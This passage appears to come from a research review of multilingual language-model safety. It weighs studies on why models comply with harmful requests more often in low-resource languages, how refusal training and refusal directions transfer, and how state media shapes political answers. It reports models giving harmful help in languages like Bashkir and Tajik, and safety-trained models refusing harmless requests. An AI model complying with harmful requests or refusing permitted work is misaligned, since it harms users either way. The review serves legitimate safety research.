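| English | 86 | 52 | 43 | 79 |
| Chinese | 76 | 59 | 68 | 71 |
| Spanish | 79 | 54 | 73 | 78 |
| Portuguese | 76 | 60 | 68 | 78 |
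| French | 70 | 62 | 76 | 68 |
| Mongolian | 83 | 73 | 85 | 84 |
| Kamba | 74 | 73 | 76 | 75 |
| Igbo | 82 | 70 | 80 | 83 |
| Hausa | 89 | 69 | 85 | 87 |
| Urdu | 74 | 68 | 72 | 76 |

Training on English examples halved the rate of harmful responses in English, but training on Kamba examples left the rate in Kamba almost unchanged, at 75 percent compared with 74 percent before. The pretraining account predicts this difference.

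The results for individual languages fit this view less well than the group averages do. With examples in all ten languages, the rate fell by 20 points in Hausa but only 8 in French, 16 in Portuguese and 17 in Chinese. English, where the rate fell by 34 points, accounts for much of the high-resource group's lead. Without English, that group's average improvement is 16.5 points.

The label "high-resource" also fits the amount of text some languages have on the web better than their share of Llama 2's pretraining text. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports that English made up 89.7 percent of that pretraining text, while French made up only 0.16 percent and Chinese 0.13 percent.

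The base model's near-equal harmful rates are weak evidence too. A base model hasn't been trained to refuse, so it should refuse almost no requests in any language, whichever account of the gap is right. Two-thirds to three-quarters of its replies were also irrelevant, so the harmful rate describes only a minority of them.

Whether Meta's chat version is safer in high-resource languages depends on the measure. Its harmful rate is lower in those languages, but harmful answers make up 32 percent of all its replies, compared with 21 percent in low-resource languages. It understood more of the requests in high-resource languages, so it both refused more and helped with more. The instruction-following rate is perhaps better evidence for the pretraining account. Meta's post-training raised it by 57.8 percentage points in high-resource languages and 12.0 in low-resource ones. However, Meta has not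 disclosed which languages that training covered, so the difference may arise because most of the examples were in English.

### Bad translation as a rival explanation

The ten languages had equal numbers of examples, but the quality varied because only the English examples were original and software translated the rest. If the software translates badly into Kamba, the Kamba training set may be partly gibberish, and even a model with excellent Kamba would learn little from it. That would also explain why English improved most. The same software translated the replies for grading, so a proper refusal in Kamba could have been mistranslated into nonsense and counted as irrelevant. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may have affected their measurements, and they could not afford a careful human check.

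Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, suspected that translated data had undermined earlier attempts at multilingual preference training. They trained their model on pairs of replies to the same prompt. In each pair, one model wrote a reply in English that was then machine-translated, and another model wrote its reply directly in the target language. The translated reply ranked lower in 91 percent of pairs, so the training steered the model away from translated-sounding text.

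Preference training then worked in many languages at once. The best version won 54.4 percent of comparisons against the original model across 23 languages. In languages absent from preference training, the win rate was up to 54.9 percent after training on five languages, compared with 46.3 percent after training on English alone. These tests measured general helpfulness in fairly well-covered languages, so they do not show how preference training would affect refusals in Kamba.

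A better test is to add text to pretraining and repeat the same safety training. Shen and colleagues tried this with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 trained further on multilingual text. After the same fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rate was 68.2 percent in low-resource languages and 55.0 percent in high-resource ones, compared with 70.6 and 57.4 percent for ordinary Llama 2. ALMA also followed instructions slightly more often in both groups. The researchers concluded that more low-resource text in pretraining helps.

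But the harmful rate fell by the same 2.4 points in both groups, so the gap did not narrow. The extra text also included none of the five low-resource languages. *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ALMA, lists German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese, Russian and English. Shen and colleagues mention that ALMA's training included Flores-200, a translation dataset with many small languages, but Xu and colleagues used that dataset in a later stage, to teach translation between the languages they had chosen. The small gain could come from almost any additional training, or from chance, since Shen and colleagues give no margins of error.

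### The position paper by Lucas and colleagues

In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case for the pretraining account. They call the problem a "pre-training bottleneck" and argue that developers should build safety into pretraining, with affected communities helping to define harm. Only 18 of the 207 studies they reviewed meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. Their central argument relies on the Llama 2 experiment, in which rates of harmful responses were equal across languages before safety training and unequal after it, and the reward model performed at chance. They acknowledge that their key figures come mainly from Shen and colleagues and need independent replication.

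Several of Lucas and colleagues' claims do not match the papers they cite. They write that harmful output rises from 1 percent in English to 35 percent in low-resource languages, but the GPT-4 experiment did not include English, and the 1 percent is an average for nine other high-resource languages. They also credit Shen and colleagues with finding that GPT-5 produces ethnic slurs in Javanese and declines a Javanese student's question about the mass killings of 1965–66. Shen and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama 2, and they used only harmful requests, so their experiment is not evidence of over-refusal, which Lucas and colleagues treat as half of the problem.

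Lucas and colleagues also write that reward models are at chance in low-resource languages "regardless of model scale". Of the two sources cited for the figure, Shen and colleagues measured one small reward model, and *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested about two dozen in 23 languages. Average accuracy in the benchmark ranged from 62.8 percent in Arabic to 68.7 percent in Portuguese. GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, scored between 81.9 and 85.2 percent in every language listed. Better translations of the test questions raised scores by 1 to 3 points. Accuracy tended to be higher in languages with more data, and *mR3* (2025) also describes reward models as weaker outside English. But the benchmark includes none of the five languages in which Shen and colleagues found accuracy at chance, so nobody has replicated that result there.

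The position paper cites Dang and colleagues for the claim that reinforcement learning across languages improves performance in low-resource languages by only 2.4 percent. That number matches the drop from 80.4 to 78.0 in the Llama 2 experiment. Dang and colleagues reported that multilingual preference training works.

Lucas and colleagues make their most important mistake when they recommend "safety context distillation during pre-training" and credit it with reducing harm by 78 to 89 percent. Their source is *Aya Model* (2024), which describes an open model for 101 languages, but Aya's developers used the method in fine-tuning. They put a safety instruction in front of harmful requests so that an early version of the model would refuse them. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned the model on the requests and refusals, with 1,360 training requests per language.

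Human annotators judged that Aya gave harmful answers to 89 to 90 percent of test requests in English, Arabic and Hindi before this step, and to between 4 and 11 percent afterwards. GPT-4 graded the languages for which the team had no annotators. By its count, the harmful share fell from 71 to 10 percent in Scottish Gaelic and from 65 to 10 percent or less in Zulu. No speaker checked the replies in those two languages, so some of the new ones may have been nonsense rather than refusals. Annotators found that 1 percent of the replies they checked in Arabic and 8 percent in Hindi were harmless only because they made no sense.

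Post-training alone therefore greatly reduced harmful answers in two low-resource languages, even though software had translated the requests. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the pretraining account, in which safety training barely works in such languages. A weaker version could still be true, in which safety training works only if the model has some minimum knowledge of the language. Perhaps Aya had that knowledge in Zulu and Llama 2 lacked it in Kamba. Aya's developers started from mT5, a base model pretrained on text in about 100 languages, and then taught it to follow instructions in all the languages Aya covers.

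Lucas and colleagues name some results that would prove them wrong. One would be reinforcement learning that matched the gains from safety context distillation without changing pretraining. But distillation did not change pretraining either, so this would only compare two kinds of post-training. Another would be a reward model that learned only from high-resource languages but judged low-resource ones equally well on M-RewardBench. That benchmark does not include Igbo, Hausa or Kamba.

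The researchers present their paper as a synthesis without new experiments, but they also report testing 20 safety classifiers, models that label text as harmful or harmless, on 50 English dialects. Before any dialect training, the best classifier scored 82.8 percent on Standard American English and averaged 67.1 percent on the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples reduced the overall gap to 0.2 points or less, although in six dialects the classifiers still missed 5.6 to 6.4 percentage points more of the harmful text. The researchers attribute this remaining difference to pretraining. But fine-tuning closed nearly all of the original gap, which would not be expected if pretraining were a bottleneck. The result may not extend to Igbo, because a model trained on a great deal of English can already interpret most of what a dialect speaker writes.

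### Evidence from other models

Wang and colleagues compared models' behaviour with the amount of pretraining text in each language. They tested four models on 2,800 prompts covering many kinds of unsafe content, in ten widely spoken languages. Professional translators corrected the prompts twice, which makes bad translation a less likely explanation for the results. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 1.0 percent of the English prompts and 37.4 percent of the Bengali ones. OpenAI has not published the mix of languages in ChatGPT's training text, so the team used figures for its predecessor GPT-3, whose training text was 92.65 percent English and less than 0.01 percent Bengali.

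In the languages in between, more training text did not consistently go with lower unsafe rates. Chinese and Arabic made up 0.10 and 0.03 percent of GPT-3's text, and ChatGPT's unsafe rates in them were 8.1 and 9.2 percent. French and German made up far more of the text, at 1.82 and 1.47 percent, but had higher unsafe rates, at 13.7 and 14.7 percent. English also has by far the most safety data, so comparing it with Bengali cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

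Studies of toxicity keep the safety training fixed by training a model on English examples to produce less abusive text, then measuring the improvement in other languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) finds that in mGPT, a multilingual model, this improvement has a correlation of 0.73 with how well the model matches sentences in each language to their English translations. Languages that the model represents more like English therefore tended to improve more. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) reproduces this pattern in only some of its models and finds that a language's share of pretraining text is the better predictor.

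This is probably the best evidence for the pretraining account, because the safety examples are the same across languages. But it shows how far safety training in English transfers to other languages, and does not test whether examples in those languages would work. It also measures whether models produce less abusive text, which is a different skill from refusing a request.

Newer studies of refusal have found mixed results. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, models trained on other languages tended to comply most with harmful requests in Latvian and Lithuanian, the most underrepresented languages in the study. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), some models fine-tuned on harmless material complied with harmful requests more in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones.

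These studies show little about how noisy text, as distinct from scarce text, affects safety training. Shen and colleagues grouped languages by available resources, but the audits found that small languages also tend to have more mislabelled pages, machine translation and scripture. A gap between Igbo and French could come from scarcity or from any of these other differences. To isolate the effect of noise, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on clean text and another on an equal amount of noisy text in the same language, then give both copies the same safety examples.

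Some evidence also suggests that models can understand a request and still fail to refuse it. Wang and colleagues told ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language. On three difficult categories of prompts, this cut the average rate of unsafe replies across Chinese, Russian, Japanese and French from 16.8 to 9.7 percent, although the instruction added nothing to the model's knowledge of those languages. For low-resource languages, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports only weak links between requests and the model's English representations of harm. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), however, argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that models often register the harm but still don't refuse.

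## The view that safety training, not web text, decides what a model refuses

A base model refuses almost nothing in any language, so refusals have to come from post-training. On this view, a model helps with a harmful request in Hausa because its developer trained it on few Hausa refusals, and more Hausa web text would not change that. To refuse, the model needs only enough Hausa to recognize a request for bomb-making instructions, which takes less skill than writing Hausa well. Developers could then close the gap by training refusals in more languages, or by making English refusals transfer better to them. In the Aya project, a round of refusal training removed most harmful answers in Zulu, which fits this account.

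Results from Meta's Llama 3.3 also support this view. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tested the model in English and Thai, which Meta officially supports, and in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean, which it does not. The model gave unsafe replies to 8.9 percent of harmful requests in Thai, 7.9 percent in English, and between 12.7 and 16.2 percent in the other four languages. Chinese has more web text than Thai, so the amount of text would predict fewer unsafe replies in Chinese. But this evidence comes from one language in one model, and the gap between Thai and Chinese is only about a dozen replies.

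### Refusal training in twelve European languages

A more direct test is to train a model on refusals in several languages and see whether the gap closes. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* reports such a test on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The researchers generated harmful requests in twelve European languages and paired each with a refusal and a harmful reply. They then trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the refusal in each pair more probable and the harmful reply less probable.

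They started from public versions of the two models that rarely refuse, and compared four training mixes. These were all twelve languages, the six with the most resources (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese), English alone, and everything except English. Each language in a mix contributed 2,889 pairs. They then tested the models on another 1,400 harmful requests per language and used safety classifiers to judge the replies. The table gives averages for the other six languages (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

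| Training mix | Pairs | 8B: harmful replies | 8B: replies in the user's language | 70B: harmful replies | 70B: replies in the user's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting version) | 0 | 59.0% | 84% | 68.7% | 100% |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 6.0% | 70% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 69% | 5.2% | 100% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 49% | 9.1% | 100% |
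| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 64% | 2.9% | 100% |
| Meta's released version | – | 18.5% | 100% | 4.4% | 100% |

In the 70B model, the equal mix nearly closed the gap, cutting harmful replies to 0.8 percent in these six languages and 0.2 percent in the larger six. With English pairs alone, the rate was 9.1 percent, and in Slovenian it was 19.8 percent. The equal mix had twelve times as many pairs, which might explain part of the difference.

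The researchers write that the equal mix worked best at both model sizes, but in their own figures it did worst of the four at 8B. Training also changed the language of the 8B model's replies. After English-only training, the share of Slovak requests answered in Slovak fell from 74 to 23 percent. Adding other languages did not prevent this, and the equal mix cut the share of French requests answered in French from 98 to 22 percent. The safety score does not reflect this problem, because a refusal in English still gives a Slovak speaker no harmful help. The 70B model almost always answered in the user's language, although the equal mix lowered the share in Italian to 86 percent.

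The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. Latvian pairs cut harmful replies in Latvian from 54 to 8 percent, whereas Kamba examples had made no difference to Llama 2 in Kamba. Training on English pairs instead lowered the Latvian rate slightly more, to 6 percent. Latvian pairs helped much less in English, where the model still gave harmful replies to 35 percent of requests.

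These results may overstate the effect of refusal training. The starting models had been through Meta's safety training before someone suppressed their refusals, so training on the new pairs may have restored an old behaviour rather than taught a new one. The test also counts harmful replies, not refusals, and includes no harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

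The researchers also gave the models 50 ordinary tasks in each language, such as rephrasing a sentence, and had another model rate the replies for correctness from 1 to 5. After training on the equal mix, the 70B model's average fell from 4.53 to 4.32 in the six larger languages and from 4.15 to 3.31 in the six smaller ones. The gap in usefulness between the two groups therefore grew from 0.38 to 1.01 points, although the same training had nearly equalised harmful replies.

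### How much noise in the safety examples matters

Many safety examples outside English are machine translations, so noise can enter during post-training as well as through the web corpus. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, designed a training method meant to tolerate bad translations. It relies on the reward gap, which measures how strongly a model prefers a safe reply to an unsafe one. For a request x with a safe reply s and an unsafe reply u,

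gap = (1/|s|) · log P(s | x) − (1/|u|) · log P(u | x)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to a reply, and |s| and |u| are the lengths of the replies in tokens. Dividing by length matters because refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap averaged 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. A typical token of the safe English reply was therefore about 4.9 times (e^1.58) as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one. In Swahili the ratio was 1.05, so the two were almost equally probable.

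Ordinary preference training widens the gap on every translated pair, including pairs that contain errors. MPO instead uses the original model's English gap as a target. For each request, it adjusts the model to minimise (β · gap in the other language − gap in English)², where β is a scaling constant. Another term keeps the model's internal representation of English requests close to what it was before training.

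The team translated 100 English pairs into six languages and trained Llama 3.1 on the resulting 700 pairs. They then tested it on a benchmark of harmful requests, counting any reply other than a meaningful refusal as a failure. Ordinary DPO cut the failure rate in Chinese from 20 to 3 percent but barely changed it in Swahili, from 38 to 37 percent. MPO, using the same pairs, cut the Swahili rate to 11 percent. Shen and colleagues had found that safety examples had little effect in low-resource languages and concluded that their model knew too little of those languages. Llama 3.1 evidently knew enough Swahili to learn from these examples, since changing only the training method made them effective.

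Zhao and colleagues varied the noise by translating the pairs with three versions of one translation system, which had 600 million, 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion parameters. Larger versions generally translate more accurately. MPO gave similar results with all three sets of translations. The ordinary methods' results varied noticeably across the sets and were worse than MPO's even with the best translations. Noise in safety examples therefore seems to matter, but how much depends on the training method. The team ranked the sets by translator size rather than by number of errors, so the test cannot show how bad translations must be before training fails.

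When the team used a poor target, the model's Swahili gap instead of the English one, the average failure rate across the six tested languages rose from 32 to 45 percent.

### How a model could share refusals between languages

English refusals can carry over to other languages only if the model treats the same request similarly in each. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every token. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded these states for the same requests in several languages and grouped them once by request and once by language.

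They compared the groupings with the silhouette score. For each state, *a* is the average distance to the other members of its group, and *b* is the average distance to the nearest other group. The score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), averaged over all states. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap.

In the early and late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's internal states group mainly by language. In the middle layers they group mainly by request, so "How can I build a bomb?" in Swahili lies closer to its English version than to other Swahili requests. This effect is strongest at layer 14 of 32. Across seven models with 28 to 64 layers, it peaked between 44 and 68 percent of the way through.

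Yang and colleagues then based safety training on this layer. They used requests in English, Chinese and Korean to train a small classifier to label the layer's states as harmful or harmless. They then trained the model to take the classifier's output into account when replying. Although none of the safety examples were in Swahili, the failure rate in Swahili fell from 46 to 8 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 56 to 13 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. With other methods trained on the same three languages, Qwen2.5's failure rate in Swahili was between 44 and 57 percent.

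In Llama 3.1, the average failure rate was 2.8 percent with the classifier on a middle layer and 8.0 percent with it on the last layer, compared with 4.4 percent for the best rival method. Changing the translation software made almost no difference, which is further evidence that a suitable method can work despite imperfect translations.

Part of this work supports the pretraining view. The classifier recognised harmful requests in Swahili more accurately when the model scored higher on a general-knowledge test in Swahili. Across the Qwen2.5 models, accuracy followed the curve c · (1 − a · e^(−b·M)), where M is the test score and a, b and c are fitted constants. Accuracy climbs quickly as a weak model improves, then levels off. The fit is very close (R² = 0.988), but a close fit is easier to get with three adjustable constants and points from a single family of models.

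### The refusal direction, and where sharing fails

Researchers can also measure how a model separates requests it should refuse from requests it should answer. They average its internal states over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first to get the refusal direction. To compare two languages, they calculate the cosine similarity of the refusal directions for each, which is 1 if the directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

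In 2025, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions were roughly parallel across 14 languages, and that a direction measured in any language with good safety training also worked in the others. Only one of the 14, Yoruba, clearly had few digital resources, and it shared the direction less strongly. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. She used one model, Qwen2.5 14B.

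| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation of harmful from harmless requests (silhouette score) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The Belarusian direction was close to the English one. The Bashkir direction was almost exactly at right angles to it, with a cosine similarity of −0.01.

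Ivanova then measured how much a direction from one language affects refusals in another, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest change possible). According to her published rates, the English direction scored between 0.81 and 1.00 in English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The Bashkir direction scored 0.01 in English, and neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction had a clear effect even in its own language. She concludes that directions from the most weakly aligned languages do not work reliably anywhere. That may be too strong, because the Tajik direction scored 0.63 in Belarusian. The scores for effects on Bashkir and Tajik are also unreliable, since the model refused so rarely in those languages that small changes in refusals greatly alter the scores.

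The English direction was useful even in the worst-served languages. When Ivanova strengthened it inside the model, the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse fell from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. In Belarusian it fell from 24 to 1 percent. The model can therefore refuse in Bashkir, but harmful requests in Bashkir usually do not trigger a refusal.

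This is a concession to the pretraining view. Strengthening the direction makes the model more likely to refuse any request, so it does not show that the model can pick out the harmful ones. The separation scores suggest that in Bashkir and Tajik the model mostly can't, at least at layer 30, where Ivanova took her main measurements. The Bashkir direction is closest to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25, so the model may distinguish requests better at other layers.

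The cause of the poor separation is less clear, because Bashkir and Tajik probably lack both web text and safety examples. Ivanova also counts every reply other than a refusal as compliance, which would include confused replies. She checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, not as a native speaker.

### What safety training costs on harmless requests

Even if a model refused harmful requests equally often in every language, it could still be more useful in some languages than others, because safety training can also make it refuse harmless requests or answer them less completely. Yoon and colleagues measured this effect in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, using 300 harmless requests per language that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). A safety-trained model and a version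 of it with suppressed refusals both answered each request, and another model judged which answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" is the share of comparisons won by the version with suppressed refusals, weighted by the size of each win.

Both versions learned their Thai from the same text, so poor Thai should weaken both replies and leave the comparison largely unaffected. The table shows how much worse the effect was outside English, in percentage points.

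| Model | Requests that sound dangerous | Same requests, replies of similar length | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +19.3 | +13.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 | – |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 | – |

According to the paper's abstract, users of other languages are consistently worse off, but this is clearly true of only two of the four models. The ordinary requests are a check on whether suppressing refusals simply damaged the models more in some languages than in others. If it did, the differences should also appear on these requests, but they disappear for Qwen2.5 and shrink by about two-thirds for Gemma 3. The effect of suppressing refusals on general tests of ability also differed little between English and the other languages, by 0.6 to 1.9 points on average depending on the model.

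"Cost" is a slightly misleading name for what happened in Gemma 3, because the judge usually found the safety-trained version more helpful in every language, though by a smaller margin outside English. The version with suppressed refusals won about 18 percent of the English comparisons and 37 percent of the others. Refusals account for most of the difference only on the hardest of the three sets of requests. On the other two, both versions usually answered, and the better reply differed mostly in practical detail and coverage.

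Suppressing refusals may not fully undo safety training, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two models from the Qwen3 8B base model. Both learned from the same 60,000 instructions, spread evenly over the six languages. One also received 20,000 more ordinary instructions, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples instead. The cost was 57.9 percent in English and averaged 41.6 percent in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. (The team left out Korean because these small models wrote it badly.)

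English safety examples thus changed English answers most, as one would expect if safety training acts mainly in the language of its examples. The released Qwen3 model also lost the most usefulness in English. The result does not explain why Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 show the opposite pattern. Both gave unsafe replies to only 3 to 9 percent of harmful requests in all six languages, so their usefulness varied across languages even though their protection was fairly even.

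### Would equal safety training give equal refusals?

If a developer gave every language the same number of equally good refusal examples and left the web corpus unchanged, refusal rates across languages should converge under the safety-training view but continue to differ under the pretraining view.

Zhao and colleagues' results with a different model favour the pretraining view. MPO reduced the failure rate in Swahili only from 98 to 92 percent in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 38 to 11 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. They attribute the difference to Qwen2.5's weak Swahili. On a Swahili instruction-following test, Qwen2.5 scored 2.4 out of 10 and Llama 3.1 scored 4.0. Qwen2.5's failures include many irrelevant replies, so the 92 percent rate does not mean that it helped with nearly every harmful request.

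But Yang and colleagues reduced the failure rate in Swahili to 13 percent in the same Qwen2.5 model, without any Swahili safety examples. Their starting rate on the same benchmark was 56 percent, compared with the other team's 98, perhaps because the two teams treated confused replies differently. Even so, the model's Swahili seems to have been good enough for Yang and colleagues' training method, though not for the other team's.

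Model size also matters. In the European study, after equal training, the 8B model gave harmful replies to 1.1 percent of requests in the six larger languages and 6.0 percent in the six smaller ones, while the 70B model did so for 0.2 and 0.8 percent. A larger model may need less text in a language for refusal training to work in that language.

Most of these findings fit the weaker version of the pretraining account, in which refusal training works once a model has some minimum knowledge of a language. Above that minimum, refusals would depend mainly on the developer's safety training. Llama 3.1 70B would be above it in Slovenian. Whether a model is above it in Swahili would depend on the model and the training method.

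To find that minimum, researchers could improve on the ALMA experiment by pretraining copies of one model on different amounts of Swahili text, then giving every copy the same safety training. They would need both harmful and harmless requests written by Swahili speakers, because a copy that understood little Swahili might appear safe by refusing everything. If the copies with the least Swahili text refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones as reliably as the others did, scarce web text could not be limiting refusal.

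## The view that who controls the text matters more than how clean it is

Refusal and political framing probably depend on different parts of training. A developer can teach a model to refuse with a few thousand examples, but is unlikely to have written any about the Vietnamese parliament or the governor of a Kazakh province. The model has to rely mostly on its pretraining text for such subjects. In some languages, that text includes a lot of government-scripted news, which quality filters do not catch.

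If this view is right, a model's political answers should differ between languages even where web text is plentiful and clean. The model should describe a government more favourably in a language in which that government controls the news, and removing spam or mislabelled pages should not change this. The main evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports six linked studies, five of them about China.

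### Scripted news in a Chinese web corpus

The first study compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, which has 189 million documents and relatively little spam, with two collections of state-coordinated media. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that, according to an earlier analysis by some of the same researchers, followed scripts from the central government. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine and carries approved news.

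To find copied text, the team split each document into overlapping five-word sequences and calculated the cosine similarity between the sequences in two documents. If each document has 500 different sequences and they share 100, the score is 100/500, or 0.2. The team set the threshold for a match at 0.2, which is low, because web pages often surround an article with menus and advertisements. Two research assistants read sample pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 percent involved copying, and the other 95 percent.

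More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text, matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64 percent is about 41 times the share of documents that come from Chinese Wikipedia. But the Wikipedia share counts only documents from Wikipedia's own web addresses, so it leaves out text copied to other sites, which the state media figure includes. When the team searched for Wikipedia text the same way they had searched for state media, 0.13 percent of the corpus matched, so a fairer ratio is about 12.

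Only 12 percent of the documents that matched state media came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked every such site would miss most of this text. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company and a machinery maker. Most matching pages share only some passages with state media, and some of the overlap is standard official phrasing that spreads without anyone copying a particular article.

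### Phrases that commercial models reproduce

The second study tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose training text is secret, had memorised state media. The team selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared each model's continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if changing fewer than 40 percent of the characters would turn the continuation into the real ending.

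Depending on the model, 3 to almost 10 percent of the state-media phrases passed this test, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. With a limit of 20 percent, about half as many passed.

The models completed state-media phrases at least as often as ordinary ones, even though the state-media phrases were harder to guess. To measure how predictable the phrases were, the team looked at how each ten-word opening continued in a sample of about 9.5 million CulturaX documents. Of the ordinary openings, 44 percent had only one continuation, compared with 6 percent of the state-media openings.

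The team chose phrases that recur often, so these rates do not show how much state media the models have memorized overall. A model could learn a slogan about Xi's doctrine from pages that merely repeat it. The models also reproduced some randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted news, which is better evidence that the companies trained on whole articles.

### Training a model on scripted news

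The third study is the only one that changes the training text. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news, from the collection used in the first study
- other news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
- general web text from CulturaX, matched by length, with anything resembling state-coordinated media removed

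Each set had 64,000 training examples, and the researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400. They fine-tuned every copy on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English, so that it could answer questions. They asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a version without the extra pretraining. If the extra text had no effect, each version's answers should be judged more favourable about half the time.

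After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80 percent of comparisons. Unscripted news also made the answers more favourable, but had a smaller effect, and general web text had the smallest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web text said yes. The version trained on unscripted news said no and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

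The two sets of newspaper articles are similar in amount, subject and editing, so neither scarcity nor noise can easily explain why the scripted articles had more effect. General web text is probably noisier than either, and it had the least effect. The experiment shows that the content of clean text can change a model's political answers, but it cannot show that content matters more than noise, because the researchers did not deliberately vary the noise.

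The effect of general web text could reflect how Chinese speakers ordinarily write about their country, or it could reflect state control. Waight and colleagues removed copied passages but could not restore the criticism that censors had deleted. They acknowledge that they capture almost none of the state's indirect influence on what people write.

Scripted news in simplified Chinese also changed answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers also became more favourable to China, though less so than Chinese ones. Because state media in one language can affect a model's answers in another, comparing answers between the two languages would understate its total effect.

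The experiment differs from commercial training in ways that may exaggerate the effect. Llama 2 had seen very little Chinese, so there was little other Chinese text to dilute the influence of the new articles. The articles also came at the end of pretraining, and recently seen text tends to influence models more. The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, all three sets had a weaker effect, which suggests that post-training in a language can offset some of what a model learned from its web text. The team did not test the reverse by training a model on a corpus with state media removed.

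### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from state media in this way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants tested this by comparing GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to 70 questions about China, such as whether a leader is a dictator or a parliament is a "rubber stamp". The team translated one answer in each pair so that both appeared in the same language, and did not reveal which was the original. On average, 75.3 percent of the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

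The assistants had to pick one answer from each pair, so the result shows the direction of the difference but not its size. A slight but consistent change of tone could produce the same percentage as a reversal of opinion. Although the result for other countries was nearly even overall, the Chinese answer was clearly more favourable on some questions and the English answer on others.

The team then tested more systems, using language models as judges. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favourable in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. The figures were 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for the more capable GPT-4o. Several models also favoured Russia and North Korea more in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. Correcting the results with a sample of human judgements made little difference.

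These questions are blunter than those most people ask, so the fifth study used real questions. The team took 822 prompts mentioning Xi or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The researchers estimate that only 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in the collection began with a question or task about Chinese politics, and nearly half of those asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay.

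The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers later repeated the comparison on newer ones. According to *Model Audit*, a web page that accompanies the paper, they used six judges from five companies. In the original study, GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judged Anthropic's. Newer models tend to favour China even more in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, strongly favours China in both languages.

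### Press freedom in 37 countries

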